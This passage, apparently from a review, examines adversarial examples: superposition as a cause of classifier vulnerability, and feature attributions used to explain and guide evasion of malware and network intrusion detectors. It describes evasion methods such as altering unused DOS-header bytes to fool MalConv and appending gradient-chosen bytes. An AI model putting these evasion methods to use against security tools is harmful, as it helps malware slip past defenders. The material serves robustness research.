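| Original score | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Perturbation | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Perturbed evidence | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Perturbed score | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

After the perturbation, class 1 still has the most evidence, but the classifier predicts class 2. Evidence for class 3 counts against class 1 because their directions are opposite, and evidence for class 4 counts against class 2 for the same reason. Class 1's lead over class 2 falls from 0.3 to −0.02, and half of that fall comes from the changes to classes 3 and 4.

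With four separate dimensions, each score would equal the evidence. The same perturbation would cut class 1's lead from 0.2 to 0.04, leaving the answer correct. A larger perturbation could change the answer only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1. That would also change the true class, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

### Calculating the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied larger versions of this classifier, with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w₁ and w₂ be the directions that the network uses to score classes 1 and 2. Among all perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one that most raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 is

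$$\delta \propto E^{\top}(w_2 - w_1).$$

In the example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which match the signs of the perturbation in the table.

PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The match was equally close when Stevinson and colleagues added ReLU units to the output. The match was weaker for attacks that do not use the model's gradients. The similarity was 0.79 to 0.86 for an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and 0.55 in the largest network for one based on random search.

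The predicted perturbation closely matches PGD's partly because the network is linear. The formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should roughly agree even in a linear network without overlap. In that case, the predicted perturbation would not involve classes 3 and 4. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Experiments that change the amount of overlap provide better evidence.

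### Removing the overlap

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack.

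| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes may by itself make the task more fragile, because it tends to narrow the gap between the two classes with the most evidence. Even without compression, accuracy was lower with five classes than with two. But the number of classes cannot explain most of the pattern, because the network's accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

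This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing superposition from an image classifier. In the artificial task, a network with one dimension per class can represent the correct rule exactly, so an attacker has nothing else to exploit. An image classifier with plenty of dimensions could still learn a fragile rule.

### Why attacks would transfer

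The best perturbation depends only on dot products between directions. If a second network has the same directions, all rotated together, the dot products are unchanged and so is the best perturbation. Two networks can therefore have different weights and still share adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that correlations in the data determine how similarly networks arrange their internal features, because a network does better if features that often occur together interfere little. They trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbors tended to occur together, the networks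 learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The account based on non-robust features attributes transfer to patterns that networks learn from similar data. The account based on overlapping representations adds that the data also affect which patterns interfere with one another. This could explain the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues measured, at least in networks as simple as these.

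Image classifiers also seem to arrange their classes in similar ways. When Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across classifiers, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. But this structure disappeared when they started from a network already trained on millions of other images. After further training on CIFAR-10, that network was nearly 100% accurate and spaced its classes about evenly, in a different order each time. If the arrangement of classes controls transfer, attacks between such networks should transfer poorly. This would be a demanding test, because their shared starting point might make attacks transfer anyway.

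### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlap matters in realistic networks by training vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They added a bottleneck, a narrow layer just before the final scores, whose width controls how much the ten classes have to overlap.

In one attack, the network classified a perturbed image of a truck as a car. The researchers used the final layer's weights to predict how the attack would affect each of the other classes. They subtracted the truck direction from the car direction, then took the dot product of the result with the direction for each class, such as "horse". They then measured how far the change in pixels pushed the network toward each class. The attack suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", roughly as predicted. When they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured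 effects, they left out the original and target classes, because the attack's goal determines the effects on those two.

The table compares this correlation with the network's accuracy in percent. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, and the defects included blur, noise and weather effects.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, images with defects | Accuracy under attack |
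|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts. The narrowest network's low accuracy does not explain this fall, because in ResNet-50, another architecture, the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%.

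The last column fits less well with superposition as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the predicted structure, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attack turned about 80% of the narrowest network's correct answers into errors, and about 85% of the widest network's. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since a wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on images with defects. That is a fair conclusion, but the figures also show that reducing the overlap between classes did not make the network robust.

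The high correlation in the narrowest network may also be partly unavoidable. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten scores, so an attack that moves an image from "truck" to "car" must also change the other scores, whether or not this helps the attack. In the four-class example, by contrast, the changes to classes 3 and 4 produced half of the attack's effect.

### A bottleneck created by weight decay

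Ordinary training can have an effect similar to inserting a two-dimensional layer, which few designers would do. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, using increasing weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. The networks represented each image in 384 dimensions. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in these representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

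They warn that standard regularization may inadvertently make models vulnerable to adversarial examples. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it measures the structure of the attacks and not how often they succeed. In the bottleneck experiment, that structure differed greatly while accuracy under attack barely changed. Tanay and Griffin found that a strong weight penalty made linear classifiers less vulnerable, so the effect of regularization may depend on the type of model.

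There is separate evidence that compression can be harmful. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues show in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that several forms of compression can make a network highly sensitive in a small number of directions, and that these weaknesses persist even under adversarial training.

### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis asked whether changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. They used networks that compress 100 internal features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, as Elhage and colleagues did.

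They trained 30 such networks and varied how often each internal feature was present, from 100% to 10% of the time. When internal features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and were generally more vulnerable. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between internal features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. One weakness of the method is that it changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should have hidden the effect rather than produced it, because inputs with fewer internal features present activate fewer units that an attack could exploit.

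In the other direction, adversarial training reduced vulnerability and the number of internal features per dimension, with the data held fixed. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

The amount of superposition did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their internal features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements leave networks less vulnerable than others. These networks also have no classes, so a successful attack increases the reconstruction error rather than changing a decision. Stevinson and colleagues address this limitation by using classifiers.

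Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training in ResNet18, because nobody has a method for varying superposition directly in that network. Its true internal features are unknown, so they estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many directions and tries to rebuild each set of activations from just a few of them. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that rebuilding the activations should be harder when more internal features overlap. The more robust the version of ResNet18, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations.

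They also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. At the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images perturbed with PGD, but it rose by only 2% under FGSM. The PGD result fits an attack that works through many internal features at once. However, an autoencoder might need more directions to rebuild any unusual image, attacked or not. Comparing the attacked images with equally noisy ones would help rule this out.

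### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis had no hypothesis for how a change other than reduced superposition could make activations easier to rebuild, but a result from a language model suggests one. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained versions of GPT-2 Small on the same text with and without adversarial perturbations. Autoencoders rebuilt the robust version's activations with 2.65% less error, which is consistent with the result for ResNet18. But stronger adversarial training also concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which could make the activations easier to rebuild even if their internal features overlap just as much. Using fewer dimensions could even increase the overlap, by the reasoning behind the weight-decay experiment.

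Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, present more direct counter-evidence. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted internal features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to the autoencoder's ith direction, the effective number of internal features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

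If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, F equals k. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training should lower F if it works by removing superposition, but its effect depended on the task and the size of the network. In small networks, it as much as doubled F when there were two classes to separate, and lowered F by up to 60% when there were ten. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with capacity to spare add internal features that help them resist attacks, while networks short of capacity drop some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

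A higher F does not necessarily mean more harmful interference, because the arrangement also matters. Bereska and colleagues add that F depends on the autoencoder's settings and is better suited to comparisons than to absolute counts. But the two measures can give conflicting results for the same architecture, so neither is a reliable proxy for overlap in a trained network.

Another experiment tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) multiplied 30 of a small network's 100 internal features by 6 to make them strong, and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network represented only the 30 strong features. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features.

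The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. With these settings, the attack's perturbations had a length of roughly 1, while a weak internal feature could never exceed 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring such features. They were also non-robust only in that they were weak. The network had no classes to predict, so the experiment does not test Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features.

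### Sufficient cause or primary cause

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in networks with too few dimensions and something else in others. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of vulnerability.

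Gorton and Lewis base their case partly on how much superposition could explain. Perturbations would look like noise because they combine many internal features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy because giving up superposition means representing fewer features. Robust networks would be easier to interpret because each neuron could stand for a single concept. A network could learn from perturbed images with wrong labels because the perturbations contain combinations of useful patterns. These explanations are plausible, but Gorton and Lewis did not test most of them separately, and other theories explain some of the same facts.

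Some vulnerable models have no obvious superposition. The softmax classifier that FGSM fooled has no hidden layer to compress features in, and decision trees, which were easy to evade in intrusion detection, have no activations. Superposition is therefore not necessary for vulnerability in general, though it could still be the main cause in deep networks. Shi and colleagues consider its importance there unresolved.

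Superposition explains fragility as the result of networks representing too much information. A rival theory also starts from compression but attributes fragility to networks using too little of the available information. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with the best possible classifiers and shows that a network's robustness can get worse as the number of inputs grows. Lu explains in a University of Iowa article (2026) that a trained network effectively uses only a small subset of the meaningful features.

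The experiments with inserted bottlenecks cannot show whether overlapping representations cause adversarial vulnerability, because they measure overlap only between classes in the final layer. The vision transformers with a wide bottleneck may have remained vulnerable because of superposition in earlier layers. Testing this would require reducing the overlap in those layers without changing the rest of the network, then running an attack designed for the changed network.

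The same limitation applies to malware and intrusion detectors. A detector that only separates malicious from benign inputs has two classes, which fit easily into a final layer of ordinary size. If superposition makes such a detector vulnerable, the overlap must be between features in its hidden layers, such as signs of encryption or of regular contact with a server. Researchers can't get the directions that represent these features from the final layer's weights, so they would first have to find them.

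## Feature attributions applied to evasive malware

Attribution methods score input features, which are already known, so researchers can use them without first finding a network's internal features. If a detector classifies a modified malicious program as benign, the attribution should point to the changes that caused the error. Amich and Eshete developed a way to check whether it does. Other researchers used attributions to argue that a malware detector relied on an uninformative part of each file, but a 2026 study of the same kind of detector found nearly the opposite.

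### Matching changes to attributions

An attack changes only some of a program's input features, so those changes must have caused the misclassification, separately or together. To find out which changes mattered, Amich and Eshete compute an attribution for the wrong prediction and look up the score of each feature the attacker changed. The sign of the score shows whether the feature pushes the detector toward "benign" or "malware", and a score of zero means it does neither.

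Suppose an attacker changes ten input features of a malicious program, and the detector then classifies it as benign. According to the attribution, six of the changed features push toward "benign", three push toward "malware" and one is neutral. The per-sample perturbation precision is the share of changes that help the attack, here 6/10 = 0.6. The per-sample perturbation error is the share that work against it, here 3/10 = 0.3.

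The general definition of precision also covers tasks with more than two classes. Let P be the number of changed input features in the perturbed sample x′ and k the number of classes. Let pos(x′, y) be the number of changed features that push toward class y, and neg(x′, y) the number that push away from it. Then

$$\text{precision}(x') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{y \neq y_{\text{true}}}\frac{\text{pos}(x', y)}{P} + \frac{\text{neg}(x', y_{\text{true}})}{P}\right), \qquad \text{error}(x') = \frac{\text{pos}(x', y_{\text{true}})}{P}.$$

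With two classes, pushing away from "malware" is the same as pushing toward "benign", so both terms in the parentheses are 0.6 in the example.

The other two metrics describe a whole set of perturbed samples. The high-correlation rate is the share of samples that evade the model and have a precision above 0.5. The average perturbation error is the mean of the per-sample errors. "Correlation" is a loose term here, because the metrics only count signs.

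### Eight models under attack

Amich and Eshete tested eight models on three datasets. They assembled the first, CuckooTrace, from 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Its 1,549 binary features record which operating system functions, files and libraries each program used when it ran in an isolated environment. The second, EMBER, is a public benchmark that describes programs by 2,351 features computed without running them. The third, MNIST, contains images of handwritten digits. Before the attacks, the models' accuracy ranged from 93% to 99.4%.

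The attacks were simple. The malware attacks changed input features step by step until the detector's prediction flipped, and on CuckooTrace they could switch features on but not off. The digit attacks added random noise to the background. All the changes were in feature space, so the experiments did not produce working malware. Amich and Eshete used LIME to explain the malware predictions and SHAP to explain the digit predictions.

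In a second experiment, they computed attributions before the attack as well, and changed only input features that supported the correct answer. The table compares the original attacks with these guided ones. All figures are percentages, and "accuracy" is the model's accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | High-correlation rate | Average error | Accuracy, guided | High-correlation rate, guided | Average error, guided |
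|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6.05 | 34.56 | 32.96 | 0 | 92.03 | 14.22 |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 21.75 | 34.96 | 38.92 | 0 | 96.25 | 6.00 |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 18.61 | 36.09 | 60.73 | 0 | 48.53 | 51.31 |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 7.80 | 66.85 | 37.86 | 1.41 | 98.84 | 3.41 |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16.27 | 33.41 | 54.62 | 0 | 48.11 | 1.21 |
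| EMBER, gradient boosting | 56.06 | 95.03 | 7.47 | 27.16 | 99.58 | 2.69 |
| EMBER, neural network | 12.08 | 96.72 | 4.89 | 11.70 | 97.80 | 2.71 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 33.10 | 44.31 | 49.40 | 24.67 | 64.50 | 43.40 |

In the original attacks, the high-correlation rate averaged 55% across the eight models, and 36% of the changes worked against the attack. An attack can have a high success rate even when precision is low for most samples. For example, the CuckooTrace neural network's accuracy fell to about 6%, but only about a third of the samples had a precision above 0.5.

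The two EMBER models averaged 96% and the other six only 42%, so the overall average of 55% does not describe a typical model. Amich and Eshete suggest that input features computed without running a program are more sensitive to perturbation. But one attack switched binary features on and the other adjusted numerical values, so the gap may reflect the difference in attacks as much as the difference in features.

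The published high-correlation rates also do not quite fit their definition, under which the rate cannot exceed the share of samples that evade the model. The gradient boosting model has a rate of 95%, but it still classified 56% of the attacked samples correctly, so only 44% evaded it. Amich and Eshete probably calculated the rate over only the samples that evaded the model.

Guidance improved the attack on every model. Average accuracy under attack fell from 21.5% to 8.1%, and the average high-correlation rate rose from 55% to 81%. This is better evidence for the attributions than the original comparison, because Amich and Eshete computed the attributions before the attack and used them to help predict which changes would work. But the unguided attacks were a weak baseline. A model's gradient also indicates which way to change each feature, and the experiment does not show whether LIME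 would do better than an attack that follows the gradient. On the EMBER neural network, guidance lowered accuracy only from 12.08% to 11.70%.

### What the metrics can support

Attacks that choose changes without knowing their effect will make many useless ones. If half of the available changes help and half do harm, an attack that picks at random will have an average error of about 50%. FGSM follows the gradient, so its error should be much lower, at least for small changes. Amich and Eshete chose their attacks for convenience and effectiveness and did not test FGSM or PGD, so the 36% figure applies to the attacks they tested, not to evasion in general.

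The share of changes that work against the attack is also a poor measure of a model's robustness. Amich and Eshete conclude that the random forest was the most robust model at the level of single features, because more than 60% of the changes worked against the attack. But the attack still reduced the forest's accuracy from 96% to 18.61%, and a version guided by feature attributions, which avoided the wasted changes, reduced it to zero.

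The metrics ignore the size of each effect, so a low precision does not mean that the evasion is unexplained. Suppose a detector gives a program a 0.9 probability of being malicious. One change lowers this by 0.6 and nine others raise it by 0.01 each, so the probability falls to 0.39 and the program passes. The first change clearly caused the evasion, but the precision is only 0.1.

The threshold of 0.5, which Amich and Eshete chose from their observations, can also exclude samples in which no change worked against the attack. A sample with five helpful changes and five neutral ones has a precision of exactly 0.5 and fails to qualify. In the guided attack on extra trees, a variant of the random forest, only 1.21% of changes worked against the attack, yet more than half of the samples had low correlation, so many of their changes must have been neutral.

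The definition of precision is stricter for digits than for malware because it averages over all nine wrong digits. Suppose a perturbed 9 is classified as an 8, and every changed pixel pushes away from 9 and toward 8, but toward no other digit. These changes are ideal for the attacker, yet their precision is only (1/9 + 1)/2 = 0.56, barely above the threshold. The 44% for MNIST is therefore not comparable with the rates for malware.

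An attribution also may not reflect the effect of the attacker's change, because it compares a feature's current value with a reference value, which may not be the value before the attack. Suppose a detector becomes less suspicious as a program imports more libraries, the average program imports 50, and an attacker raises the number from 10 to 20. The change helps the attack, but an attribution that uses the average as its reference will show this feature pushing toward "malware", because 20 is still below 50. The problem is smaller for CuckooTrace, where a feature that the attacker switched on has only one other possible value, which is its original one.

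A more direct method would use the original program as the reference and treat only the changes as players in the Shapley calculation. Ten changes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to run every one through the detector and calculate exact Shapley values. These would measure how much each change contributed to the evasion, without relying on LIME's approximation.

The guided attacks give a rough idea of the size of LIME's errors. In logistic regression, a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other features' values. Accurate attributions would therefore have left no harmful changes, so the remaining 6% is probably LIME's error. For the random forest, 51.31% of the guided changes still appeared to do harm, although every sample evaded the detector. The features' effects may have depended strongly on one another. Amich and Eshete also suggest that LIME,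 which fits a linear model, may explain complex models such as random forests poorly.

An attribution method can also give different results each time it is run. SHAP's values differed by about 1% on average over 100 runs on the same digit. A difference that small matters mainly for features with scores near zero, because it can reverse their sign. Amich and Eshete give no such figure for LIME, which they used for seven of the eight models. They also warn that an attacker can manipulate attributions.

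### A detector that seemed to read the header

Attributions can also suggest a weakness before anyone attacks it. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) examined MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs directly from their bytes. Earlier attacks had evaded MalConv by adding bytes, but nobody had clearly explained why they worked.

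A Windows program starts with a DOS header, a 64-byte remnant of the MS-DOS operating system. Modern Windows uses only two of its fields, which identify the file type and give the position of the next header. The COFF header and the optional header follow, with the information Windows needs to load the program. The sections after them contain the code and data.

Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that compares an input x with a baseline b that should contain no information. The attribution of input feature i is

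$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attributions then add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline.

Byte values are codes rather than quantities, so MalConv converts each byte into eight learned numbers. The researchers computed an attribution for each number and averaged the eight attributions to get one score per byte. They used an empty file, represented by MalConv's padding symbol, as the baseline. They rejected a file full of zeros because MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

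The COFF and optional headers together received more credit than any other part of the file. Some bytes of the DOS header also did, although Windows ignores them. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned little from the code and data, where malicious content usually is. They then changed only unused bytes in the DOS header, and 52 of 60 malicious programs evaded the detector.

The attack confirms that a few meaningless bytes could change MalConv's classification. The evidence is weaker for the abstract's broader claim that the network learned nothing meaningful from the main code section, because the researchers measured a large effect from that section too.

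The choice of baseline may also have inflated the header's importance. Because the baseline is an empty file, the attributions explain how MalConv distinguishes a program from an empty file, rather than malware from benign software. A byte that occurs in every program can therefore receive credit even though it doesn't help identify malware. Demetrio and colleagues point out that most of the DOS header is the same in every Windows program. A direct test would be to give every program an identical DOS header and measure MalConv's accuracy. If accuracy did not change, MalConv would not need the header to classify ordinary files, even though an attacker could exploit it.

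Some information in the headers is useful, however. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) used a version of SHAP to explain a deeper byte-level network's output on six ransomware files. The most influential features included a checksum of zero and a missing security certificate. Neither makes a program malicious, but many malicious programs have incorrect checksums, so a human analyst might also check for them. The location of an attribution therefore does not show whether the detector has learned something useful.

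### The same attack on another MalConv

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a new MalConv and got very different results. The DOS header received 0.8% of the total attribution, and the body of the file received 86%. When Canale repeated the header attack on 1,000 malicious programs that the model detected, it succeeded on one.

The table compares the two versions of MalConv with Coull and Gardner's network.

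| | MalConv, 2019 | MalConv, 2026 | Deeper network, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | EMBER | Malware from SOREL-20M, benign programs from open-source toolchains | 7.3 or 15.6 million programs, from malware databases and private sources |
| Part of file read | First 1 MB | First 2 MB | First 100 KB |
| Attribution method | Integrated gradients, empty file as baseline | Gradient times input | GradientSHAP, 4,000 programs as reference |
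| Most influential parts | COFF and optional headers | Body of the file | Spread throughout the file |
| Success of DOS-header attack | 52 of 60 | 1 of 1,000 | Not tested |

Both studies used MalConv, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference in attack success. The training data is a more likely cause. Coull and Gardner trained three versions of one architecture. In the version trained on the least data, the first layer's strongest responses to malware were concentrated in the headers. In a version trained on more data and with dropout, they were spread throughout the file. The same architecture can therefore depend on the headers to different degrees. The version that depended on them least was also the worst detector, with an F1 score of 0.869, compared with 0.943 for the version trained on the least data.

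In the slides for their paper, Coull and Gardner say their results partly contradict those of Demetrio and colleagues and suggest that the network's depth, its training data and the way it combines information from different parts of a file all matter. In a separate talk on attacks against MalConv, the security company FireEye (2019) reported that a larger training set had made the model more vulnerable.

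The two attribution results conflict less than they seem to. Demetrio and colleagues found that the COFF and optional headers received the most attribution, while Canale's 0.8% covers only the DOS header. The DOS header makes up about 0.03% of a 235 KB file, the median size in another of Canale's experiments, so 0.8% of the attribution is roughly 30 times its share of the bytes.

The attribution methods also differ, since gradient times input uses the gradient only at the file itself, while integrated gradients averages it along a path. If a network is almost certain of its answer, small changes barely affect the output, and the gradient at that point may not reflect what made the network certain. Applying one attribution method and one attack to both sets of trained weights would separate these differences from differences in what the networks learned. It would also rule out the possibility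 that Canale's version of the attack was weaker.

### Where the credit falls and what the detector needs

Canale explains the failure of the header attack by the header's low share of the attribution, 86% of which went to the body. Another of Canale's results makes that explanation doubtful. Given only the first 4 KB of each file, which normally include all the headers, the classifier separated malware from benign programs as well as it did with the whole file, so it did not need most of the body.

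This can happen if a file contains the same evidence in several places. The network may use all of it, so the attribution spreads credit across the file, although any one part would be enough. Redundant evidence would also explain why the header attack failed, since changing a few dozen bytes would leave the rest of the evidence in place. Removing the headers could test this by showing whether the network still classifies the file the same way from the body alone.

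Attributions on the original file also don't score bytes that an attacker has yet to add. When Canale added random bytes to the end of the programs, none of the programs evaded the detector. With 10 KB of bytes chosen using the model's gradient, 16.8% evaded it. An attack's success depends on which values the attacker can insert and how many, so a low attribution for part of a file does not mean that part is safe.

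Canale found that the new MalConv was accurate partly because it had learned to recognize the toolchains, the software that turns source code into a program, behind its benign training programs. Those programs came from a limited set of toolchains, so the large share in the body does not necessarily mean that the network had learned to recognize malicious code. It raised a false alarm on only 0.09% of benign programs from familiar toolchains, but on 29.9% of those from a toolchain it had not seen in training.

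A toolchain leaves traces throughout a program, so a detector that recognizes them can have most of its attribution in the body. Such a detector has the same kind of fault as the invented intrusion detector that recognized a laboratory machine by its "time to live" value. An attribution for the intrusion detector would identify a single feature with a known meaning, so an expert could spot the fault. For the malware detector, the attribution gives only positions in a file, and Canale discovered the fault by testing the detector on different software.

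Coull and Gardner could sometimes go further by translating highlighted bytes back into parts of a program. Their network gave weight to the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker adds to programs. The header's contents are encrypted and effectively random, so they should be useless to a classifier. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to detect whether the header was present. Much malware is built with other companies' tools, so the header's presence is weak evidence that a program is benign. This explanation is plausible, but it came from the researchers' knowledge of Windows programs, and they did not test it by adding or removing the header.

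### Choosing changes by attribution

Recent work uses attributions to decide what to change, as Amich and Eshete did in their guided attacks. In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) trained a language model, RoBERTa, to classify programs from a sequence of 16 function calls, then attacked it. They used integrated gradients to find the calls that contributed most to a "malware" verdict.

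Wheeler and colleagues trained one version of the detector on about 9,600 programs and another on about 148,000. Both were about 95% accurate. The attack succeeded on 88% to 91% of malicious samples against the first version and 62% to 70% against the second, depending on the number of rounds. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, close to 100% and 94%, but those leave out samples in which the attributions identified no call to change. They changed the extracted sequences and did not build working programs, though they argue this would be possible.

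These results do not show how much the attributions helped. The detector sees only 16 calls, so changing several of them at random might also fool it often. Wheeler and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of random changes. Amich and Eshete did compare guided attacks with unguided ones.

The single-round attack on the second version could not change about 28% of the malicious samples, because none of their function calls had a positive attribution and so none appeared to support the "malware" verdict. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that parts of a function's name pushed toward "malware" but that the other parts outweighed them. The baseline may be another reason, since integrated gradients explains only the difference between the detector's outputs on the sample and on the baseline. If the detector already classifies the baseline as malicious, there may be little or no positive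 difference to assign to the calls.

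## Explaining evasion of network intrusion detectors

An attribution for a byte-based malware detector identifies positions in a file, which an expert still has to interpret. Intrusion detectors that read flow records should be easier to explain, because each input feature has a known meaning, such as the duration of a connection or the size of its smallest packet. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the input features that make these detectors easy to evade. Other researchers argue that the weakness often comes from the datasets instead.

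### Important and sensitive input features

Zhang and colleagues' framework, ETA ("explainable transfer-based attack"), makes adversarial examples on a surrogate that combines neural networks with tree-based models. It changes only a few input features, which it selects by measuring each one's importance and sensitivity.

For importance, ETA uses SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's performance on a whole dataset instead of to one prediction. Write ℓ for the loss, Y for the correct label and f_S for the model's average prediction given only the input features in a set S. The value of S is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the average loss:

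$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)].$$

The importance of an input feature is its Shapley value for this v.

Zhang and colleagues measure an input feature's sensitivity by attacking it alone and recording how often the attack succeeds. Changing one feature rarely fools detectors that judge single packets, so for those they measure how far performance drops instead. By default, ETA takes the ten most important features and classifies those with a sensitivity above 0.33 as non-robust and the rest as robust.

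The term "non-robust feature" comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who use it for patterns in the data that can span thousands of pixels. In ETA, it means a single column of a traffic record, and both measurements depend on a trained model as well as on the data.

ETA's definition would miss the weakness in the earlier example with 10,000 weak inputs. Their sum was a fragile pattern, but changing any one of them by 0.05 has almost no effect, so ETA would classify none of them as non-robust. But ETA's narrower definition has the advantage of linking a weakness to a specific feature, so an operator can look at "flow duration", for example, and ask why it separates malicious from benign traffic.

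### Deleting, isolating and comparing the features

Zhang and colleagues claim that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, and that these examples transfer between models because different models learn the same non-robust features. They tested these claims on two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and Kitsune.

The ETA paper deleted the non-robust features step by step and attacked the detector after each step. The attack success rate fell gradually, and the attack barely succeeded once all of these features were gone. This is partly true by construction, because ETA labels a feature non-robust when attacking it works, so deleting all such features removes the changes already known to work. The result was still not guaranteed, since the detector might have come to depend on other features that were just as easy to exploit, or an attacker might have combined several changes that fail separately.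 A better test would let a different attack change any remaining feature, and would compare the result with deleting equally important but insensitive features.

Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on non-robust features alone. Accuracy stayed high and hardly depended on how many of these features they used. They infer that high accuracy does not show that a detector has learned the essential characteristics of malicious traffic. That warning is sound, but the experiment does not show that non-robust features are special. The same number of randomly chosen features would also give high accuracy if almost any few features in the dataset separate its classes.

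To study transfer, they measured how many non-robust features two models share. If S₁ and S₂ are the models' sets of non-robust features, the overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}.$$

They compared five models and found that transfer tended to rise with overlap. Adversarial examples made on AlertNet, a neural network, evaded one model 35% of the time, where the overlap was 0.42, and another 92% of the time, where the overlap was 0.5.

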